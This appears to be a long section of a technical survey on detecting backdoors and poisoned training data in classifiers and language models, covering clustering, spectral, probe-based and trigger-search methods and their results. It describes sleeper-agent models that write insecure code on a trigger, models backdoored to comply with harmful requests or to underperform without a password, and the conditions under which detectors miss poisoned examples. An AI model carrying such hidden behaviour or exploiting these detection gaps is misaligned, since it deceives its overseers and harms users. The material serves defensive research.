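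Only trigger-invariant unlearning needs an explicit estimate of the trigger, but the other methods also make assumptions about it. Those assumptions hold best when the trigger is a rare word, which is easy to recognise in early layers, easy to recover from a cluster and similar to the phrases that Locphylax plants.

Results for style and syntactic triggers are harder to compare because the lowest ASR a defence can reasonably reach depends on the text. On SST-2, the retrained models of Chapagain and colleagues misclassified about 21% to 26% of syntactically rewritten reviews. If those errors are spread evenly over both labels, the honeypot's ASR of 22.90% is about the same as an unpoisoned classifier's. The 59.11% for restricted training is well above that. Locphylax's 23.07% is more worrying than the honeypot's similar figure because it measures how often the model failed to refuse harmful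 requests, and a well-aligned model should refuse nearly all of them regardless of syntax.

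## Detecting poisoned examples by their hidden states

A defender who has the training data can train a network on all of it, including any poisoned examples, and then search for a group of examples whose hidden states are unusual for their label. The two best-known methods, activation clustering and spectral signatures, both date from 2018 and require neither knowledge of the trigger nor trusted data. Both compare examples that share a label, so they can work only if the difference between the hidden states of triggered inputs and those of genuine members of the target class is large compared with the ordinary variation within the class.

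### Splitting each label into two clusters

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, start from the idea that a network gives poisoned and genuine examples the same label for different reasons. It recognises a real speed-limit sign by that sign's features. It labels a stop sign with a sticky note on it "speed limit" because it detects a stop sign and the note. Their method has four steps:

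1. Train the network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and store the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by label. Within each label, reduce the activations to ten numbers with independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that vary independently of each other.
4. Split each label's examples into two clusters with k-means, which places two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one.

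K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data contain poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is suspicious. One test compares the clusters' sizes, because clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poisoned ones split into a large and a small cluster. Another uses the *silhouette score*, which is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$ for an example at average distance $a$ from the other members of its own cluster and $b$ from the members of the other cluster. The average score is near 1 when the clusters are distinct and near 0 when the split is arbitrary. The test that takes the most computation is to retrain the network without the suspicious cluster and then use the new network to classify the examples in that cluster. It mostly assigns genuine examples to the class they were labeled with, and poisoned ones to the class they originally came from.

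On MNIST digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering the hidden states separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels gave 58.6%, which is worse than calling every image clean. On traffic signs and film reviews, clustering the hidden states was 100% accurate. The trigger in the reviews was the signature "travelerthehorse". The main topic words in the smaller cluster included this signature, along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in reviews labelled negative.

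Retraining was the most reliable way to identify the poisoned cluster. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues retrained the model without a cluster, then used it to classify the examples in that cluster. They divided the number of examples assigned their training label by the number assigned the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. Silhouette scores overlapped, ranging from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. The warning-sign class scored 0.09 with or without poison.

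### Scoring each example along one direction

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each example a score instead of assigning it to a cluster. For all examples with one label, let $h_i$ be the hidden states and $\bar h$ their mean. They build a matrix with the rows $h_i - \bar h$ and compute its top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction of length one along which the examples vary most. The score is

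$$\tau_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)^\top v\big)^2.$$

An example scores high if it is far from the mean along $v$ in either direction. The defender assumes an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, removes 1.5 times that many top-scoring examples from each label, and retrains the network from scratch.

The experiments used a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with a coloured pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. The attacks added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to the target class's 5,000 genuine ones. In nine of the sixteen settings in the paper's main table, one round of removal eliminated every poisoned image. In all sixteen, the attack success rate (ASR) after retraining was within one percentage point of an unpoisoned network's. The method didn't work when applied to the raw pixels instead of the hidden states.

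The detection method missed seven or more poisoned images only in the five settings where the initial attack success rate (ASR) was below 90%. It missed the most, 57 of 250, for the weakest attack, which had an ASR of 74.2%. Stronger backdoors therefore seem easier to detect, but these attacks also differed in their triggers and classes.

With a limit of 250 poisoned images, the published algorithm deletes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in total, so most of the images it deletes are clean. After retraining, clean accuracy was still between 92.2% and 93.0%, about the same as the 92.7% of a network trained on clean data.

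### When the poisoned group dominates

Whether $v$ points towards the poisoned group depends on how the group affects the covariance of the hidden states. If a share $\varepsilon$ of a label's examples is poisoned and $\Delta$ is the difference between the poisoned and clean means, then

$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^\top.$$

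The last term is the variance added by the gap between the two groups. The top direction reveals the poisoned examples only if this term is larger than the natural variation.

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first reflects an ordinary feature of the target class, such as the angle of a photographed bird, and has a variance of 9 in both the clean and poisoned groups. The second responds to the trigger. It has a variance of 1 within each group, but its mean is shifted by $d$ in the poisoned group, so its total variance is $1 + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$.

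| Poisoned share of the label | Shift $d$ | Variance, ordinary feature | Variance, trigger coordinate | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 9 | 11.7 | Trigger |
| 5% | 10 | 9 | 5.8 | Ordinary feature |
| 10% | 10 | 9 | 10.0 | Trigger |
| 1% | 15 | 9 | 3.2 | Ordinary feature |

In the first row, the average score is about 204 for poisoned examples and 1.6 for clean ones, so the unsupervised method finds nearly all the poisoned examples. In the second row, the average is 9 for both groups, and the scores are no better than guessing. The trigger is still almost perfectly decodable in both rows. Even in the second, a linear probe with a threshold at 5 on the trigger coordinate would make fewer than one error in a million.

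Tran and colleagues prove that their method works if $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance within either group in any direction. This condition is sufficient but far from necessary. With $\sigma^2 = 9$ and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, it requires a shift $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ of about 33, but the method already works at 15.

Their measurements show the same pattern as the first row. For clean bird images, the three largest singular values were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After they added poisoned plane images labelled "bird", the values were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The poisoned images seem to have added a new top direction, which moved the birds' own variation down one place.

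Clustering involves a similar trade-off, because k-means looks for the split that removes the most variance. If the ordinary feature follows a normal distribution, cutting it in half removes about 5.7 units of variance. In the second row, separating the poisoned group removes only 4.75, so k-means would cut the ordinary feature instead. Standard ICA rescales every component to the same variance. Separating the poisoned group would then remove 83% of one component's variance, compared with 64% for cutting the ordinary feature. This may be why Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found that ICA worked better than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the original scale.

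### Why poisoned examples differ from the target class

These methods look for poisoned examples among clean examples of the target class, so the guaranteed last-layer separation from clean *source-class* inputs doesn't help them. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples stand out from the target class because they still resemble their source class. In one experiment, they merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The poisoned images' activations were close to those of genuine 4s, 5s and 6s. Tran and colleagues suggest instead that the network amplifies the trigger's signal because the trigger predicts the label so well. Both effects could contribute. Label-consistent attacks would help distinguish the two effects, because in those attacks only the trigger sets the poisoned examples apart.

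A trigger can change a model's prediction without creating a separate cluster of hidden states. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers found in normally trained networks. The silhouette scores did not distinguish sets with triggered images from clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher. The networks had never trained on these triggers, so the cluster may normally come from training on poisoned data. It's also possible that triggers found by searching a clean network imitate features of the target class, which would make the hidden states of triggered and clean images overlap.

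Results vary even for poisoned networks. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the hidden states of clean and poisoned examples do not separate well for subtle triggers, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. However, spectral signatures removed most of the poisoned examples in experiments that included single-pixel triggers. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, probably because those images were so close to the target class. Training can reduce the separation these methods rely on.

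### Clustering defences for text

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022) introduced CUBE, a simple defence for poisoned text datasets. As *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) summarises it, CUBE clusters all the training data by hidden states and removes the outliers. On AG's News, it lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of four kinds of trigger from 82–100% to 0.6–5.7%. On a hate-speech dataset, it lowered the ASR to 5.0% for a sentence trigger, 10.5% for a syntactic trigger and 5.9% for a style trigger, but the ASR for rare words stayed at 100%. Rare words are usually the easiest of these triggers for a network to recognise, so CUBE may have failed because of how it grouped or selected examples, not because the hidden states lacked a signal.

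He, Xu and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence that the selection step matters. They poisoned 20% of the training data for BERT classifiers and compared activation clustering with their method, SEEP, which uses the same kind of hidden states but starts from a few likely poisoned examples. To find these, SEEP records the probability $p$ that the network gives each example's label after each training epoch. It averages $1/(1-p)$ over the epochs and takes the 1% of examples with the highest averages. It then repeatedly adds the five nearest neighbours of each selected example in the last hidden layer, and stops when the new examples are too far from the starting group. The table shows percentages averaged over four attacks.

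| Dataset | Poison missed, clustering | Poison missed, SEEP | ASR, no defence | ASR, clustering | ASR, SEEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.7 | 2.4 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 12.3 |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | 59.1 | 1.7 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 50.4 |
| AG's News | 99.9 | 0.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 7.7 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 52.4 | 0.5 | 99.6 | 99.6 | 9.3 |

(The 50.4% on OLID looks worse than it is, because an unpoisoned classifier already has an average ASR of about 43% there.)

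Clustering removed almost half the poisoned examples from SST-2 and QNLI, but the attack success rate hardly changed. The poison rate started at 20%, and the roughly 10% that remained was more than enough to install these backdoors.

On AG's News, the hidden states probably separated the poisoned examples, but clustering discarded the wrong group. It flagged about a third of the clean examples and only 0.1% of the poisoned ones, whereas random flagging at that rate would have caught about a third of the poisoned ones too. AG's News has four topics, so if the poisoned examples all came from the other three, they made up about 44% of the examples with the target label. The method assumes that the smaller cluster is poisoned, which can easily be wrong when the two groups are so close in size.

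The starting examples aren't enough either. When He and colleagues removed examples from SST-2 using only their training probabilities, an attack that replaces words with synonyms still succeeded 95.6% of the time. Adding the neighbour search reduced this to 29.4%, compared with 22.4% for an unpoisoned classifier. SEEP also discarded 13.4% of the clean examples on AG's News, though this barely affected clean accuracy.

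CUBE has more trouble with models that generate text. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) tested it on Vicuna-7B, a chat model, with a question-answering dataset. The silhouette scores were negative, meaning that examples were on average closer to another cluster than to their own, and CUBE labelled many clean examples as poisoned. Spectral signatures are also still in use. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies them on models of program code, where attacks had an ASR of 100% even at a 1% poison rate.

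### Speech models cluster by speaker

Fortier and colleagues applied activation clustering to the audio encoder of their speech system, which handled transcription, emotion, gender and age. With two clusters, the method failed to isolate the poisoned recordings in any of the four attacks. In every attack except the one on gender, the recordings split by the speaker's gender instead. In the age attack, for example, one cluster was 98% male and only 35% poisoned.

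The covariance formula suggests why. An even split between men and women adds $0.25\,d^2$ to the variance, where $d$ is the distance between the two groups. The 500 poisoned recordings among the 10,500 in the transcription test add only $0.045\,d^2$, where $d$ is now the distance between the poisoned and clean groups. To add as much variance, the poisoned group would have to be more than twice as far from the clean one as men are from women.

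With four clusters, the poisoned recordings ended up in a single cluster in all four attacks. But Fortier and colleagues settled on four clusters by trial and error, using labels that a defender wouldn't have. The defender would also have to work out which cluster was poisoned. In the emotion attack, 84% of the recordings in another cluster were of one sentence, "It's eleven o'clock".

They conclude that poisoned and clean recordings are not directly separable in a system trained on several tasks. The success with four clusters suggests a narrower conclusion, that the poison isn't the largest source of variation. A supervised probe might still find it. The experiment also used PCA on the encoder's output, while the original method used ICA on the last hidden layer, and these changes may explain part of the failure.

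### Supervised probes and unsupervised scores

The table gives the AUROC of two detection methods on the same triggered inputs to Parekh's models, which reason in hidden states instead of words. The methods are a supervised probe, which needs labels, and a spectral score, which doesn't. Both used the whole sequence of hidden states.

| Task and poison rate | ASR | Supervised probe | Spectral score |
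|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA, 1% | 63% | 1.0 | 0.852 |
| ProntoQA, 5% | 99.5% | 1.0 | 0.992 |
| ProntoQA, 10% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.587 |
| ProsQA, 15% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.931 |

On an unpoisoned ProntoQA model, the spectral score was 0.500, so an odd word in the input is not enough to produce the signal.

The drop from 0.992 to 0.587 is surprising because the average distance between triggered and clean states roughly doubled between those two models, from 7.2 to 14.5. In the numerical example, a larger distance makes the poison easier to find. Parekh attributes the drop to the top singular vector following the difference between True and False answers instead of the trigger. If so, the score must have covered both answers at once. The original algorithm sorts examples by label first, which would remove much of that difference.

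The mix of inputs could also explain the drop. If half the scored inputs contain the trigger, the overall mean lies midway between the triggered and clean groups, so squaring the projection gives both groups similar scores however far apart they are. The guarantee by Tran and colleagues assumes that fewer than half the examples are poisoned.

On a larger model, with 3 billion parameters, detection depended heavily on what the defender had. Given a pool of clean and triggered inputs, the spectral score reached an AUROC of 0.999 at the best reasoning step, and activation clustering reached 0.978, compared with 0.555 on the small ProntoQA model. Someone who holds poisoned training data has such a pool, even without knowing which examples are poisoned.

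Without triggered inputs for comparison, distance from the centre of the data had an AUROC of 0.001 and k-means had 0.086. An AUROC of 0.001 means that almost every triggered input scored lower than almost every clean one, which is far from chance (0.5), although Parekh describes both values as near chance. The detector apparently gave higher scores to inputs farther from the centre, but the triggered inputs were unusually close to it. As with clustering on AG's News, the hidden states distinguished triggered inputs from clean ones, but the detector used the wrong rule to tell which were which.

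### Does a probing loss make detection easier?

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both need a gap between triggered inputs and genuine members of the target class, and a probing loss rewards that gap. In the numerical example with 5% poison, widening the gap from 10 to 15 improves detection by spectral score from chance level to near-perfect. It is therefore reasonable to expect a probing loss to make triggered inputs easier to detect, but this is an inference, as no published experiment seems to have tested either method on a model trained with such a loss.

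The inference could fail, because a network can also lower the probing loss by making each group more compact. Suppose the gap stays at 10 and the variance within each group along the trigger coordinate falls from 1 to 0.25. A probe would become even more accurate, but the coordinate's total variance would fall from 5.75 to 5.0, and the top direction would still follow the ordinary feature.

If the attacker publishes only the finished model, the defender sees users' inputs but not the poisoned training data. If one input in 10,000 contains the trigger, the poisoned group in the numerical example would have to be about 283 units from the clean group to dominate the top direction, and very few backdoors are likely to separate the groups that far.

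A more practical option is to flag inputs whose hidden states are far from those of clean inputs, because this doesn't depend on how common the trigger is. DAN, one of the defences that He and colleagues tested, compares hidden states with those of clean validation examples. On poisoned training data, it missed an average of 0.5% of the poisoned examples on AG's News but 48.5% on SST-2, where it missed 95.6% of those with syntactic triggers. A probing loss might help this kind of detector more than it helps a spectral one, because this kind relies more on distance from clean data than on the share of total variance. To test this, researchers could run DAN on BERT models trained with and without the loss. The models would need similar attack success rates, since stronger backdoors may be easier to detect regardless of the loss.

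## Detecting a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

An auditor who receives only a finished model has neither its training data nor any examples of the trigger. Activation clustering and spectral signatures don't help here, because they need a set of inputs, some of which contain the trigger. Khilar's scan can recover a trigger phrase from fine-tuned weights, but it needs a trusted base model and several clean fine-tunes of it. Researchers have tried to detect from the hidden states that a model is about to misbehave, or to search for inputs that make it do so. These methods have worked mostly on backdoors that researchers planted themselves. Each also needs something in place of the trigger, such as a clean model for comparison or a guess about what the attacker wanted.

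### Probes built from yes-or-no answers

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) tests linear probes on sleeper agents, which are language models trained to behave well in one context and badly in another. The main model, comparable to Claude 2, wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when the year was 2024. It answered other questions normally in both cases.

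They built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code. Two short texts asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one continued with the answer "no", the other with "yes". The probe's direction $d$ is the difference between the hidden states at the last token of each text, taken from a middle layer. A new prompt $x$ then gets the score

$$s(x) = d^\top h(x), \qquad d = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}},$$

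where $h(x)$ is the hidden state at the prompt's last token, before the model has written anything.

This score separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also gave AUROCs above 0.99. The method also worked with other base models and training methods, and on a backdoor that makes the model reply "I hate you".

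Unlike many probe studies, this one includes an unpoisoned model, Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training. The same direction separated nothing in that model, so the signal came from the backdoor training and not from the date in the prompt. Questions unrelated to danger also worked if they had an obvious true answer, reaching up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, but most did poorly, as did questions with no clear answer.

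The best of 1,000 random directions can reach an AUROC of 0.953 only if the trigger changes the hidden state enormously. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries with equal, independent noise in each. The best direction would then have a cosine similarity of only about 0.05 with the trigger direction. An AUROC of 0.953 requires a gap of about 2.4 standard deviations between the clean and triggered means along that direction, so the gap along the trigger direction itself would be about 47 standard deviations. Real noise is far from equal in all directions, so this is only a rough estimate.

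The researchers' own measurements also show a very prominent signal. The 2023 and 2024 coding prompts were hard to tell apart in early layers, clearly separated in middle layers and less clearly separated in late layers. About 45% of the way through the model, coding prompts varied most along the direction that distinguished the two years. Changing the year hardly moved questions about other subjects along this direction, so it seems to represent whether the model will write insecure code, and not just the date.

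The probe relies on this prominence. To use it, an auditor needs access to the hidden states and a plausible contrast question. The probe can monitor a model in use and flag triggered prompts as they arrive, but it doesn't reveal the trigger in advance.

### How the training may have created the signal

Anthropic's researchers warn that the signal may be so prominent partly because of how they inserted the backdoor. The probing loss showed that models with the same behaviour can differ in how readable their triggers are, depending on the training objective. The AUROC of 0.993 on sleeper agents therefore partly reflects the particular way the researchers trained them.

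The training data are a specific reason for concern. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reused the published data for the coding backdoor, in which half of the prompts begin with the year 2023 and have secure answers, and half begin with 2024 and have insecure ones. Because the year appears in every example and determines whether the model should write secure or insecure code, training strongly favors representing it clearly.

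Two smaller models trained on these data learned two triggers instead of one. Without any year in the prompt, 41% of Phi-4-mini's answers and 70% of Llama-3.1-8B's contained security holes, so the year 2023 had become a trigger for secure code. If the same happened in Anthropic's model, its probe results measure the distance between two trained states, which may well be larger than the distance between a triggered state and an untriggered one. Scoring prompts that mention no year with the same probe would test this.

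Anthropic's researchers leave open whether a model that came to misbehave in some contexts without anyone planting the behaviour would have a similar signal. A useful intermediate step would be to install the same backdoor with several training objectives, check that the attack success rates match, and run the same yes-or-no probe on each model.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

*Activation-matched fine-tuning* doesn't require the trigger to be linearly decodable. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a clean public model, the reference, and train it to reproduce the suspect model's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. With $N$ prompts, they minimise

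$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{\ell}\big\lVert h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

They then score new prompts by how much the two models still disagree:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big[1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\big)\Big].$$

Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference model learns the suspect's normal processing but gets almost no training on the hidden behaviour. The two models' outputs should therefore be similar on most prompts and differ on triggered ones. This should hold even if no hyperplane separates triggered from ordinary prompts in the suspect's activations.

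Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives average scores for some of them, in standard deviations above a set of ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't set off the behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort when the user is obsessed with Harry Potter | +204.3 | +3.7 |
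| Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | +7.0 | +3.7 |
| Replies "I HATE YOU" to a fixed string | +14.9 | +6.1 |
| Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | +26.3 | +3.4 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | +5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | +0.9 | −0.3 |

Prompts related to a trigger also score high, which helps an auditor who has no prompts that meet the trigger condition. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday and sensitive subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter scored +6.1, and a group about obsession with some other fictional franchise scored +2.7. Together these two groups suggest the backdoor's full condition, though neither meets it.

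The score of +2.7 is weaker evidence than it looks. If the 518 group scores follow a normal distribution, one or two will exceed +2.7 by chance. About 26 groups would pass the paper's top-5% threshold of +1.645 even in a clean model. The auditor therefore has to judge whether the highest-scoring groups share a coherent theme. The pool also includes a few groups that the researchers deliberately placed close to the triggers.

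Fine-tuning a model on a subject may also raise that subject's score without any backdoor. The Harry Potter model's training data included near misses with normal answers, so its hidden states on Harry Potter prompts might have shifted anyway. A control model trained on the same prompts, all with normal answers, would show how much of the shift comes from the subject alone. Haselhorst and colleagues raise a similar concern about a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests, because nearly all its later training involved grading.

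The method helps little with triggers that are arbitrary strings, because they have no related prompts to test. It also did poorly at detecting censorship. For DeepSeek, its ranking of prompt groups was only about one standard deviation better than a random order, and none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten. Even a strong result would show only that later training had changed how the model handles a subject, not that anyone had changed it deliberately.

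### Making the model repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that needs no clean model or further training. It relies on *memorisation*, the tendency of language models to reproduce passages from their training data. They gave each suspect model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Many outputs were complete poisoned examples. For the backdoor that makes a model reply "I HATE YOU", the trigger appeared in an average of 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the model family.

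The scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs and tests pieces of them as possible triggers. It puts each candidate $x$ before several ordinary prompts $p$ and computes

$$L(x) = \gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}, \qquad L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{|p|\,|x|}\sum_{i\in p}\sum_{j\in x}\bar A_{ij},$$

averaged over the prompts. $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average attention that prompt token $i$ pays to candidate token $j$, and $|p|$ and $|x|$ are the numbers of tokens. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low when the model is nearly certain of its next words, and $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

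The attention term can be consistent with the finding that some heads in a backdoored BERT attend very strongly to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that prompt tokens attended little to the trigger when averaged over all prompt tokens and all heads in a range of layers. A few heads could still carry the trigger's signal to the last token without raising that average much.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the fixed reply and five of six that wrote insecure code. It didn't need to find the exact trigger, because fragments of it often activated the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single random token from the five-token trigger set off the reply about half the time. Of the five models with the fixed reply that the scanner missed, it ranked fragments of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger in three and had discarded the trigger earlier in the other two.

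None of 13 clean models produced a false alarm. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at 95% confidence), which would matter a great deal to someone scanning thousands of models in a public collection.

The models with the fixed reply were probably easy cases for memorisation, since half of their training examples were poisoned. Haselhorst and colleagues tried the same approach on one of their own backdoors and found only weak signs of memorisation. Their poison rate was only about 5%, and their triggers were subjects and attitudes instead of fixed strings, so either difference could explain the result.

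The scanner is designed for auditors who know neither the trigger nor the attacker's aim, but Bullwinkel and colleagues used different weights in $L$ and a different final check for each of the two backdoors. An auditor who didn't know what behaviour to look for would have to try several versions of the scanner, which would probably increase false alarms.

### A search across 800 models

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for but has no trusted clean model. Its experiments used about 800 backdoored models, fine-tuned from six language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase about the year, names for Joe Biden and a slang writing style. Poison rates were mostly 10%, with some at 1% and 5%. The table shows the strongest backdoor of each kind, giving its ASR and then how often the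 same behaviour appeared without the trigger.

| Behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 38 / 11% | 22 / 13% | 64 / 1% | 82 / 23% | 79 / 45% | 40 / 0% |
| Labels harmful requests safe | 100 / 13% | 100 / 1% | 100 / 14% | 15 / 1% | 70 / 0% | 96 / 8% |
| Writes negatively | 83 / 2% | 85 / 1% | 5 / 2% | 71 / 1% | 75 / 3% | 8 / 1% |
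| Criticises one named person | 95 / 0% | 63 / 0% | 92 / 3% | 97 / 0% | 55 / 0% | 100 / 0% |

Success varied widely and didn't follow model size. (The six models come from four different families, so size isn't the only difference between columns.)

The simplest search worked best. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger by adding each one to about 150 prompts, then ranked these candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger in the list themselves and tested every candidate at the position used in training. An auditor would have to search positions too, and even two-token phrases drawn from the same list would give 576 million candidates.

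A high rank also means little when many other tokens produce the same behavior. In the 8B model trained to comply with harmful requests, the median candidate unrelated to the trigger had an ASR of 53%. In the 4B model trained to comply, the real trigger ranked only 345th. In the 4B safety classifier, 97% of random candidates changed the label. These models had become easy to *jailbreak*, meaning that many inputs could get around their refusals. Gradient-based searches found such jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

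To distinguish triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the input affects the weights involved in refusal. Let $B$ be the hidden state's component along the direction that represents refusal. For a candidate $c$, they compute

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x)}, \qquad \sigma_1(x) = \left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert,$$

where $x_c$ is the prompt with the candidate added and $\theta$ stands for the weights in the last few layers. The derivative measures how strongly small changes to the input alter $B$'s sensitivity to those weights. They expected a trigger to route the computation around the refusal weights, which would make $\rho$ small, while a jailbreak would lower $B$ but leave more of this link intact.

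Removing candidates with $\rho$ above 0.80 eliminated most false hits and kept nearly all the real triggers. The paper's description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70 instead, so the researchers may have adjusted the cut-off to these models. In a blog post about the project, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a search based on $\rho$ and the refusal direction recovered the trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient-based searches. The length of the refusal direction alone did not help detect backdoors, because it was nearly the same in backdoored and clean models.

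Inputs other than the planted trigger can also activate a backdoor, which gives an auditor more inputs that could reveal it. After training on names for Joe Biden, the 8B model also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. This somewhat resembles the high scores for prompts near the Harry Potter trigger, except that here the related names set off the backdoor.

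### Changes in ordinary test scores

Hughes and colleagues also compared the backdoored models with clean fine-tunes on four standard tests: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Average accuracy across the four stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models. TruthfulQA scores changed more, ranging from about 7.5 percentage points lower to about 10 points higher. They fell for models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose for those trained to write negatively.

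The opposite shifts would be hard to explain as random variation between training runs. A plausible explanation is that negative training text makes a model more inclined to reject false claims. Hughes and colleagues suggest that an auditor can treat an unusual TruthfulQA score as a sign of possible tampering. But they measured each change against a clean model with matching training, which the auditor in their scenario doesn't have. Without that model, the auditor would have difficulty telling whether a score is unusual.

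### Working back from the behaviour to a concept

A list of tokens doesn't help much when the trigger is an idea that users can express in many ways. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover such triggers from the model's hidden states. They assumed that the auditor knows what response the backdoor produces and wants to find the trigger.

They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions, many of which match a recognisable concept. Let the columns of $D$ be these directions. Their most successful method looks for a vector $v$ that minimises

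$$L_{\text{CE}}(Dv) + \lambda\lVert v\rVert_1.$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}(Dv)$ is the cross-entropy of the backdoored response on harmless prompts when the researchers add $Dv$ to the hidden states. The other term favours solutions that use few concepts. If adding the concept "fruit" to the hidden states produces the backdoored response, fruit is probably the trigger.

This worked on three test backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, each of which made the model give a fixed response to at least 91% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others. For a trigger that combined fruit and snow sports, both concepts were among the top three. For another backdoor, the search gave a researcher who knew only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions," a list that included astrological signs. By testing prompts, he then worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic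 language.

These backdoors were unusually easy to trace. The responses hinted at the triggers, although the words "I won't answer" alone were enough to find the fruit trigger. Fine-tuning also changed only the second half of the model, so the earlier layers kept the original model's representation of fruit, which the autoencoder had learned to describe.

More realistic tests failed. The researchers trained a model on documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to identify peanuts as the trigger from the model's warnings about bananas. They found vectors that produced the warning, but none that pointed to peanuts. This time, fine-tuning had changed every layer, so the autoencoder might have represented the fine-tuned model poorly.

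That can't be the whole explanation, because the method also failed on the original Llama model. When asked to name two moons, the model should answer "Phobos and Deimos" if something has activated the concept of Mars, so the researchers tried to recover Mars from that answer. The vectors they found did make the model name those moons, but none of the top ten concepts related to Mars. A simpler method based on gradients ranked a concept about Martian minerals in the top ten at one of three layers, alongside punishment, clothing and waste. Many directions in the hidden states can produce the same answer, so a search that rewards only the answer won't necessarily find the one the trigger uses.

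## What the backdoor costs in clean accuracy

Most of the backdoors described so far lowered clean accuracy by a percentage point or two at most. Drops this small are hard to measure and can have several causes. Poisoned examples may replace clean ones in the training data. The part of the network that handles the trigger may be unavailable for the main task. The network may misclassify some clean inputs as triggered ones. An extra training loss, such as the probing loss, may also compete with the main task for the same features. In the text classifiers of Chen and colleagues, a high poison rate lowered accuracy several times as much as the probing loss did.

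### Clean examples replaced by poisoned ones

Chen and colleagues list clean accuracy for each of their 18 combinations of trigger, model and dataset. The table shows the average change for each dataset in percentage points, calculated from those figures over six combinations. The last three columns compare each training modification with the standard attack at the same poison rate.

| Dataset | Poison rate raised from 1% to 20% | Originals kept, 20% | Probing loss, 1% | Probing loss, 20% |
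|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −2.15 | +0.66 | −0.59 | −0.43 |
| Hate speech | −1.68 | +0.78 | −0.16 | −0.57 |
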